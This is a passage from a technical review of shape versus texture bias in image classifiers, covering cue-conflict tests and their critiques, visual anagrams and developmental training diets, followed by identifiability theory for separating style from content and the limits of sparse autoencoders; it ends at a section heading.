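The first experiments used simpler pictures. Four convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) recognised objects about as well as people did, in colour and in greyscale. They did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on pictures that showed only edges. This fits the idea that the networks need texture, but they had never trained on anything like a line drawing, so they might have failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs.

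Geirhos and colleagues made these images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They also used 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur that filled the frame. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks classified every one of these source pictures correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, the technique that matches Gram matrices, to redraw the objects in the textures. They used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings, or 80 per category.

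Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise meant to cut short further processing. They then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The researchers didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions and told participants there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories.

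If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that gives the shape for 100 images, the texture for 300 and something else for the other 880 therefore has the same shape bias, 25%, as one that gives the shape for 320 and the texture for 960. This matters because both people and networks seemed to find a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote.

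The experiment shows which clue networks follow when shape and texture indicate different objects, which almost never happens in ordinary photographs. People often take it as evidence that networks learn only surface properties, but the texture of elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, much as stripes are of a zebra.

### Training on repainted photographs

BagNets had shown that small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so networks might not use whole shapes because the task doesn't require them. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by redrawing every picture in ImageNet in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The brushwork has nothing to do with the label, so a network can't use it to classify the picture. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network couldn't score well just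 by having learned the quirks of one method.

A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. Repainting also made local evidence much less useful, as intended. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones when trained and tested on those. By the same measure, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on the repainted pictures. It also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them, which is less surprising given that the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

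The same architecture can learn to prefer shape when trained on different pictures, so the preference for texture doesn't come from the architecture alone. The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, though not to blur. Another version, trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%). The researchers may be right to credit these gains to greater reliance on shape, but repainting also makes the training pictures far more varied, which could help by itself.

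Shape bias also rose in some later models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested many of them on the original images. Adversarial training raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 27% at its weakest setting to 74% at one of its strongest. Three versions of DINOv2 leaned significantly towards shape, as did one of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. But the rise was far from universal. One vision transformer that classified 84.5% of ImageNet correctly had a shape bias of only 30%.

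### What the ratio hides

Kim and colleagues doubt that these percentages can be compared. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures, though the second is ten times better at both. A model's shape bias can also rise while it gets worse at recognising shapes, if it gets worse at recognising textures faster.

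They also object to the test restricting the possible answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but only cats and dogs are on the list, the test records "cat". With the restricted list, convolutional networks recognised on average 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures in the original images. With all of ImageNet's labels available, they recognised 4% and 21%. From these averages, the formula gives a shape bias of 40% with the restricted list and 16% with all the labels, so the choice of list can matter as much as many differences between models.

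The third complaint is that style transfer doesn't control how much of each cue ends up in the image. In one example of a keyboard covered in elephant skin, the keyboard is barely visible. The supposed textures can also contain recognisable shapes. When people labelled both cues in the original images, they got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. A classifier that labels the keyboard image "elephant" may therefore be using the only recognisable cue.

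Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 photographs in 20 classes. For ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, they reduced each photograph to white contours on black. For ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Instead of counting only correct first guesses, they looked up the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all of the network's guesses for image $i$ and calculated

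$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

once for the $N$ shape images and once for the texture images. If the correct labels for three images rank 1st, 2nd and 100th, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. A network's shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

The new images are much easier to recognise. With all labels available, convolutional networks averaged 46% on the shapes and 63% on the textures. People also agreed more about the new images. Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.73 to 0.98 for shape and from 0.29 to 0.80 for texture. Part of this improvement arises because each new image has only one cue, while the originals had two competing ones. The researchers also picked classes for which the cue is distinctive.

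Measuring shape and texture separately reverses some of the earlier rankings. The table shows four ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways.

| Training | Shape bias on the original images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, random cropping | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A longer modern recipe with blended images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
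| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The modern recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes, but its shape bias hardly changed because it also got better at recognising textures. Strong adversarial training more than tripled the basic network's shape bias but made it worse at recognising shapes. On the new images, the basic network relied on shape and texture almost equally. Kim and colleagues also found that networks more sensitive to both cues tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, which suggests that shape and texture may not be competing cues. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 both relied more on shape than on texture.

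However, REFINED-BIAS no longer measures quite the same thing. It never puts shape and texture in conflict, so it can't show which one a network would follow. Its shape and texture images also come from different classes, so a network's "preference" compares, for example, how well it recognises an hourglass by its outline with how well it recognises a strawberry by its surface. The researchers validated the test partly by checking whether four training methods expected to encourage the use of shape raised the shape preference. All four did on the chosen classes. On classes without such a distinctive cue, none of the four had a significant effect, but adversarial training did, although it was expected not to. The sensitivities seem more useful than the new preference score.

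### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A classifier can prefer a cue without relying on it. Suppose a classifier gives each class three points if the texture matches and two if the shape matches, then picks the class with the most points. It labels a cat with zebra stripes a zebra, by three points to two, and it chooses the texture match whenever texture and shape conflict. But if we blur the stripes of a real zebra, the outline still earns "zebra" two points, which is enough if no other class shares that outline. If every class has its own outline, the classifier could lose all its texture information without making a mistake.

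A classifier can also rely on texture to recognize some animals even if it goes by shape when the two conflict. Suppose shape counts for three points and texture for two, and horses and zebras have the same outline. The classifier then labels the striped cat a "cat", because shape outweighs texture. But it can't distinguish a zebra from a horse without the stripes.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make this distinction and argue that cue conflict measures only preference. They also argue that the original test favoured texture in networks and shape in people. The borrowed texture carries colours and small pieces of outline. It usually covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the image gets more evidence for the texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have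 nudged them towards shape.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for the point about backgrounds. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they removed the texture around the objects and measured shape bias again. It rose substantially across their 86 models, even though none had learned anything new about shape. The increase was about as large as the one that training on repainted pictures had produced on the original images.

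### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on a cue by weakening it in photographs and counting how many answers were still correct. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contours of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time clicking on category names instead of icons.

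The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

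Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With better training, the same architecture relies much less on local shape. Of the models compared, CLIP is the most similar to people.

But the comparison between shape and texture is unfair because the researchers removed far more of the shape than of the texture. They measured that a nearly identical setting of the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. If we divide the basic ResNet-50's accuracy losses by the share of each cue removed, the shape figure is still about twice the texture figure. But this assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share removed, which nobody has shown. The missing half of the texture might matter little, or the remaining half might be just enough for the model to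 classify the images. A Gaussian blur removes more texture, leaving about 35%, but it also removes about a third of the shape. It gave similar patterns when the researchers used it on whole datasets.

Shuffling also adds a grid of sharp edges where the pieces meet. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines over unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while full shuffling cut it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with shuffling. So the edges account for a good part of ResNet-50's loss of accuracy under shuffling, but not most of ConvNeXtV2's.

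Even allowing for these problems, including the grid lines, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the basic ResNet-50 mostly counts local textures. Each piece of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly more than the patches the largest BagNet uses to classify photographs. A network that only added up evidence from small patches, wherever they were, should keep most of its accuracy when the pieces are rearranged, but the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28%.

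Kim and colleagues object to the suppression method for different reasons. When they applied it to networks trained in ways meant to encourage reliance on shape, they found either no shift or a shift towards texture. They also argue that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on ratios. The complaint about ratios is weaker here than against shape bias, because each score compares a network's accuracy with its own accuracy on untouched photographs, which was between 86% and 95% for all the models in the main comparison. The failure to detect the expected shift counts against the method only if training on repainted pictures makes networks rely more on shape, which is part of what is in dispute.

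### Photographs, tissue and farmland

The answer also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The performance of networks trained on everyday photographs dropped most when local shape was disrupted. Those trained on medical images generally depended more on colour. This makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, but not for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on satellite or aerial images depended more on texture than the others did, and also on colour. Fields and residential areas are recognisable from repeating patterns and often have no characteristic outline.

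The same variation exists within ImageNet. In 88% of its classes, disrupting local shape harmed classification more than weakening texture did. Zebras, corn, guacamole, spiders' webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. A single percentage cannot describe a network's reliance on shape or texture, because that reliance differs between classes such as zebras and teapots.

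### The same parts in a different order

Doshi and colleagues changed only the arrangement of a picture's parts, whereas cue conflict and suppression change the parts themselves or the quality of the surface. Each visual anagram in their study consists of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Both images therefore have the same colours and textures within their pieces.

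They made the pairs with a diffusion model. At every step, the model predicted how to remove noise from the picture to make it look more like a wolf, and how to remove noise from the rearranged picture to make it look more like an elephant. The researchers put the second prediction back into the original order, added it to the first and used the result for the next step. The picture gradually came to look like a wolf in the original order and an elephant when rearranged.

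The 72 pairs covered nine kinds of animal, and a model scored only if it named both animals in a pair correctly. A classifier that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could label half the images correctly and still score zero. Guessing would score about 1.2%.

| Model | Both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
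| DINOv2 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP | 77.8% |

SigLIP is an encoder trained on images and captions, like CLIP. The version in the table is slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the transformer trained on labels (75.0% against 76.4%), so general accuracy doesn't explain the gap between them on anagrams. The best models came close to human performance. The pieces form new edges where they meet, and a classifier might have learned to use those edges. The BagNets are a useful control for this, because they should have been able to do the task if those edges were enough.

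Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training raised shape bias a great deal but barely changed the anagram scores. Kim and colleagues found much the same for adversarial training with their own test, but they found that training on repainted pictures improved the recognition of contours. The results for repainted pictures may differ because a network can get better at following contours without getting better at putting them together. Across all 86 models, shape bias and anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each explains about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score was better than shape bias at predicting how well a model copes with noise and whether it classifies by the object or by the background.

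A network may score low even if it makes some use of arrangement. If ResNet-50's successes on the two pictures in a pair were independent, its score of 16.7% would mean that it named about 41% of single pictures correctly, well above the 11% expected from guessing. Some networks may also score low because the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, a style they may handle poorly. High scores are easier to interpret, because a model can't identify the animal just from pieces that are identical in both pictures.

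### A visual childhood

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, but classifiers normally train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference explains part of the gap in shape bias between people and classifiers. They adjusted the training pictures to match published measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. In one version, each pass through the training data stood for two months of life. All the test pictures were sharp.

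On a collection of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The researchers had tried many settings on a smaller collection and kept three. The first raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The second raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the third raised shape bias to 0.90, within the human range. This trade-off is another sign that more shape bias isn't always better.

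Blur, the usual explanation, contributed surprisingly little to shape bias. A network trained with only the development of sharpness had a shape bias of 0.41, while one trained with only the development of contrast sensitivity reached 0.73. Low contrast sensitivity removes the faint components of a picture, which tend to carry texture, and leaves the strong ones, which tend to carry the outlines of objects. The network also made fewer choices based on shape when the stages were shuffled in time.

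Because shape bias is a ratio, a score of 0.90 could in principle come from a network getting worse at using texture instead of better at using shape. A second test makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. It uses scenes whose contents are arranged to form a larger abstract shape, so recognising the shape means combining widely separated parts of the picture. The network trained on the strongest diet named the shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted pictures. It also beat the large multimodal models that Lu and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%, although newer models have since replaced those. But it still missed the shape in almost two-thirds of the images, even though its shape bias was close to a person's.

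### From behaviour to features

All these experiments measure a model's answers. They can show that an answer depends on texture or on arrangement, and sometimes rule out a class of explanations. For example, a model that solves most of the anagrams must combine information from different pieces, whatever its features are like.

They are less informative about what a network represents when it fails. A classifier that calls the elephant-skinned cat an elephant might have no feature for a cat's shape, or it might have an excellent one but give more weight in the last layer to the evidence for elephant skin. Earlier studies that Burgert and colleagues review point to the second possibility in some networks, whose deeper layers contained shape information that the classifier didn't consistently use. Adding a new final layer to such a network could change its shape bias without changing its earlier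 features.

Success is also ambiguous, because a network could get the cat right by recognising the whole outline or just one ear. Doshi and colleagues estimated which parts of an image mattered most to a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. These were often small fragments rich in texture, even though the network's shape bias was high.

They also took two transformers and, in one layer at a time, stopped each patch from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away. In the middle layers of DINOv2, this sharply reduced the anagram score. Blocking nearby patches instead made little difference. The transformer trained on labels, which had a low anagram score to begin with, depended less on distant patches.

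Finally, they compared activations for different pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another encoder trained with captions, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar activations even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. By the last layers, activations were more similar for two wolves made of different pieces than for a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered more than showing the same animal, even in the last layer. This comparison is much closer to evidence about features than any shape bias score. But it uses whole sets of activations, so it can't show whether EVA-CLIP has a single direction for wolves or where in the model such a direction might be.

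## Can style and content be separated in principle?

A model may or may not keep style apart from content, but there is a more basic question, which is whether a collection of images contains enough information to separate them at all. Suppose two sets of hidden numbers determine every image $x$. One set is the content $c$, such as which animal is in the picture, and the other is the style $s$, such as the palette and the brushwork. An unknown process $f$ turns them into pixels:

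$$x = f(c, s).$$

A learner is given many images but never $c$, $s$ or $f$. Content is identifiable if enough images would determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the unit of measurement. If it isn't identifiable, any model that separates content from style must rely on something besides the images to do so.

### Two explanations for the same images

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that images alone are not enough to learn disentangled representations. In a disentangled representation, a change to one hidden factor changes only one of the learned numbers.

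The case of two variables shows why. Let $c$ run from doglike to catlike and $s$ from photographic to painterly. Both are standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), and they are independent. Now define

$$u = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables $u$ and $v$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, this makes them independent. So $u$ and $v$ have the same joint distribution as $c$ and $s$. We can also recover the old variables, since $c = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $s = (u-v)/\sqrt2$. A process that starts from $u$ and $v$, converts them to $c$ and $s$ and then applies $f$ therefore produces the same images as the original process, with the same frequencies.

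In the first description, a painting of a cat might be at $c = 1$, $s = 1$ and a photograph of the same cat at $c = 1$, $s = -1$, so only the style differs. In the second, the painting is at (√2, 0) and the photograph at (0, √2), so both numbers differ. The images alone give no basis for choosing between the two descriptions, and rotating by other angles gives infinitely many more.

The argument also holds for continuous variables that aren't normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues stretch the scale of each variable until it is normal, rotate as above, and then undo the stretching. The new variables have the original distribution, but each of them depends on all the old ones. More data doesn't solve the problem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with learning from labels, where even simple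 methods reach the right answer given unlimited examples.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, that the learner sees single images without labels, and that $f$ could be almost anything. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but didn't prove one. Dropping some of these assumptions can make the factors identifiable. For example, if $f$ only adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and the factors are independent and not normally distributed, an older method called independent component analysis can recover them.

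Labelled examples of $c$ also help, because a linear probe trained on them would learn to add $u$ and $v$ and divide by √2. The probe would recover content perfectly, even though the representation has no separate number for it. A probe's success is therefore not evidence that a model has separated style from content.

Real images may also have structure that a learner could exploit if it has the right inductive bias, meaning a tendency towards certain kinds of solution. Locatello and colleagues tested the biases of existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The models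 were all small autoencoders of a kind used in 2018, so the scores may be a poor guide to current encoders, but the theorem applies to any learner.

### Pairs that differ only in style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can separate content from style when it is given pairs of images with the same content and different styles. Engineers often make such pairs by cropping or recolouring an image. In the two-variable example, the painted and photographed cats would form a pair. They differ in both $u$ and $v$, but $u + v$ is √2 for both, so the learner can find that they share this sum by comparing them.

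Let $x$ and $\tilde x$ be the two images in a pair, and let $g$ be an encoder whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term penalises different outputs for the two images. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the outputs are spread. Without the entropy term, the encoder could give every image the same output. Contrastive training approximates this objective by pulling the outputs for a pair together and pushing those for different images apart.

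Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the best encoder recovers content up to an invertible transformation, so its output contains all the information about $c$ and nothing else. They assume that

- $f$ is smooth and invertible, so each image has only one possible content and style;
- the hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of them can occur;
- content never changes within a pair, while every style variable sometimes changes, including by small amounts in any direction;
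- the encoder outputs as many numbers as there are content variables;
- there is unlimited data and training finds the best solution.

They don't assume that content and style are independent. Content may influence style, as when an animal's species influences its colour.

The proof first constructs an ideal encoder, which recovers the content $c$ from the image and rescales it so that the outputs spread evenly over the allowed range. Paired images then get identical outputs, and the outputs have the highest possible entropy for that range. Any other optimal encoder must also match paired outputs and reach this entropy. If its output depended on style anywhere, small changes of style there would change the output, and some pairs would no longer match. So the output can depend only on content. Finally, the proof shows that a smooth function of content can't spread its outputs evenly over the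 range if it discards some of the content.

The theorem separates content as a group from style, but it recovers content only up to an invertible transformation. If species and pose are both content, each of the encoder's numbers could therefore be a mixture of the two, and there may be no single direction for cats. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that style can be recovered.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content variables and five style variables, then predicted both from the encoder's output. Predictions of content scored at least 0.98 in every setting, where 1 is perfect. Predictions of style scored 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when they were correlated and content influenced style. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because content partly predicts style when the two are related. A probe could therefore predict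 style from the output of an encoder that represents only content.

### The experiment on rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues then rendered scenes containing one of seven objects, including a teapot, a cow and a hare, under a coloured spotlight. They knew the true value of every hidden variable, and some of these variables depended on one another. Hares, for example, tended to match the colours around them, as camouflaged hares do in the wild.

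They made pairs either by editing the finished picture, as engineers do in practice, or by changing the hidden variables and rendering the scene again. The table shows how well they could predict some of the variables from the trained encoder's output. Random guessing would score about 0.14 on object class.

| How the paired images differed | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
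|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops, colours distorted | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Rendered again with new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The encoders mostly lost what varied within the pairs. Distorting the colours removed information about hue, and cropping removed information about position. Neither edit changes the object's class, so by the theorem the encoder should have kept the class in every row. But with small crops alone, it identified the class no better than chance.

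One likely reason is that two crops of the same picture share a background colour, which an encoder can match without learning anything about the object. Distorting the colours as well removes this shortcut, and the class score rises to 1.00. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that class is then the only content left. That seems too strong, since they could still predict the object's position with a score of 0.69 and the spotlight's with 0.93.

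The paper gives several reasons why practice departs from the theory. Editing a picture can change several hidden variables together, while the theorem requires small changes in every direction. Colour distortion also creates colour combinations that the renderer never produces. In simulations, encoders with too few outputs learned a mixture of some of the content, while encoders with too many used the spare outputs for style. The right number of outputs for real photographs is unknown.

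### Who decides what counts as content?

In this theory, content is whatever stays the same within every pair, so training on recoloured pairs makes colour part of style, whether or not the engineer intended it. If two species of bird differ only in feather colour, recolouring a picture of one could make it look exactly like the other. The picture would then no longer determine the species, so species can't be a content variable of an invertible $f$, even though people would call it content. An encoder trained on these pairs would learn to treat the two species as the same.

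If two bird species differ in their beaks as well as their colour, an encoder trained with colour distortion could discard colour and still distinguish them. So whether colour distortion is harmless depends on what other evidence the images contain. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge caution with medical images for this reason, and classifiers of stained tissue do seem to depend on colour.

One could conclude that the distinction is arbitrary, because the same images, made by the same process, have different content depending on which edits an engineer happened to choose. On this view, the claim that an encoder has learned content is almost uninformative, because the encoder was trained to ignore everything else.

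The other answer is that the distinction depends on the purpose. A model that identifies bird species needs colour, but one that counts birds doesn't, so the two should be trained on different pairs of images. Once a researcher has chosen how the images in a pair will differ, there is a fact about which properties stay the same, and the researcher can be wrong about it. For example, when von Kügelgen and colleagues rotated whole pictures, the object's position changed along with its orientation, and the encoder lost much of the information about both. This result couldn't have been a surprise if content were simply whatever a researcher called content.

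The second answer is more convincing, but an encoder trained to ignore colour and one trained to ignore position might both separate content from style perfectly and still represent different things.

### Collections without pairs

Most images don't come in matched pairs, but a learner may have separate collections, such as photographs and cartoons. Matching the collections as wholes isn't enough to separate style from content. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) gives the example of a program that translates handwritten digits into printed ones. The program could turn every "7" into a "3" and still produce printed digits in exactly the right proportions if it changed other digits to compensate.

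Researchers need further conditions to rule out such mistakes. According to *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026), some earlier results require all the hidden variables to be independent within each collection, and at least $2d_s + 1$ collections, where $d_s$ is the number of style variables. Ten style variables would require 21 collections. A 2025 result by Shrestha and Fu requires only two collections, but content must be independent of style. That independence is doubtful in art, since a painter may well use different colours for seascapes and portraits.

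Another approach allows style to depend on content if each hidden variable affects only a few of the observed values. This assumption might hold for the colour of a small object, but a change of lighting affects nearly every pixel. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* gives a different condition that allows style to depend on content without requiring this sparsity.

Class labels can also help. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) gives guarantees for learning concepts from the differences between classes, without assuming a particular mathematical form for $f$. A concept that varies little between classes, such as the medium in a collection made up almost entirely of photographs, would presumably be hard to recover this way.

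A more modest goal is to recover only part of the structure. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves that one can identify how the sets of hidden variables behind different observations overlap. For two parts of an image, this would separate the variables that affect both, such as lighting, from those that affect only one. But according to the paper, researchers can rarely check whether the assumptions behind such guarantees hold in practice.

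### When sparse dictionaries recover the true features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also usually learns from single images, so it can't use image pairs to get around the impossibility theorem. It relies instead on an inductive bias towards reconstructing each activation from few features. Whether this bias favours separate features for style and content depends on how often the two occur together.

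Suppose a layer has one direction for "cat" and a perpendicular one for "painted", and every image has one or both properties at strength 1. If an SAE learns these two directions, its sparsity penalty is 1 for an image with one property and 2 for an image with both. If it learns directions along the diagonals instead, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, for every image. When a fraction $p$ of the images has both properties, the average penalties are $1 + p$ and 1.41, so the separate features have the lower penalty only if $p$ is below about 41%. An SAE with room for more features could lower the penalty further by learning "cat", "painted" and "painted cat".

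Every real image has a subject, a medium, a palette and some kind of lighting, so style and content always occur together in images. They might occur together less often in a model's activations, because a model could treat an ordinary photograph as the default and activate style features only for images that depart from it. Whether real models work this way is an empirical question.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) generally fails to recover the true features fully unless they are extremely sparse, meaning that hardly any input has more than one active. Recovery becomes complete in the limit of extreme sparsity. In their example, three features in two dimensions have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the second and third point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0,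 so the strongest feature looks weak and another disappears. The analysis assumes that features occur independently, which is unlikely for photographs, where boats tend to appear with water.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a recovery theorem with a less extreme condition, which limits the number of features in each data point. According to the paper, recovery becomes much harder, or even impossible, if the theorem's conditions don't hold.

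Correlation causes a different problem when an SAE has too few features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that such an SAE can reduce its error by mixing part of one feature into another. If most watercolours in a collection were landscapes, a "landscape" feature might include some of the look of watercolour. When two features tend to exclude each other, the SAE mixes in a negative amount instead, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this.

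Categories also form hierarchies. Every poodle is a dog, for example. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead to feature absorption, in which one feature responds to poodles and another only to the remaining dogs, so neither represents dogs in general. The paper also shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without containing any true features. As a remedy, it proposes tying some of the learned features to directions that researchers already know, a form of the supervision that Locatello and colleagues called for.

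Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in its data while missing most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, Top-k recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. In an image model, that could mean finding a feature for grass but missing one for a rare bird.

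The random features in this test had no hierarchy or correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add both in *SynthSAEBench*, and they treat success on their artificial data as a minimum requirement for trusting an SAE on a real model. One SAE design with a more powerful encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting interference between features, without learning the true features.

Researchers don't have a list of a real image model's true features to compare against, but they can train an SAE twice and check whether it finds the same features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that two runs will nearly agree if reconstruction is accurate, features that occur in the data are close to perpendicular, no two features always occur together, and the features' strengths vary in certain ways. If zebras were the only striped things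 in an image collection, stripes and zebras would always occur together, and the proof would not apply.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, with 4,096 features, 40 of them active for each image patch. They matched the features from two runs and measured the overlap between the sets active for the same patch (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). For a standard Top-k SAE, the overlap was 0.52, or about 27 of the 40 features. Their best version raised it to 0.59. Another version, with a more powerful encoder, had reached 0.997 on artificial data but only 0.36 on DINOv2. It still reconstructed the activations more accurately than the others. Nelson and colleagues suspect a problem with the training process.

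Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true features. Two runs could agree perfectly on combined features such as "painted cat" and both miss the separate features "painted" and "cat".

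## Where style and content are found inside trained models

A proof that style and content can be separated under certain conditions doesn't establish what CLIP, DINOv2 or Stable Diffusion has learned. Studies of trained models seem to contradict one another. Researchers have reported that CLIP has features that ignore style, that CLIP keeps style while DINOv2 suppresses it, and that image encoders preserve style but language models favour content.

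### Does CLIP keep style or ignore it?

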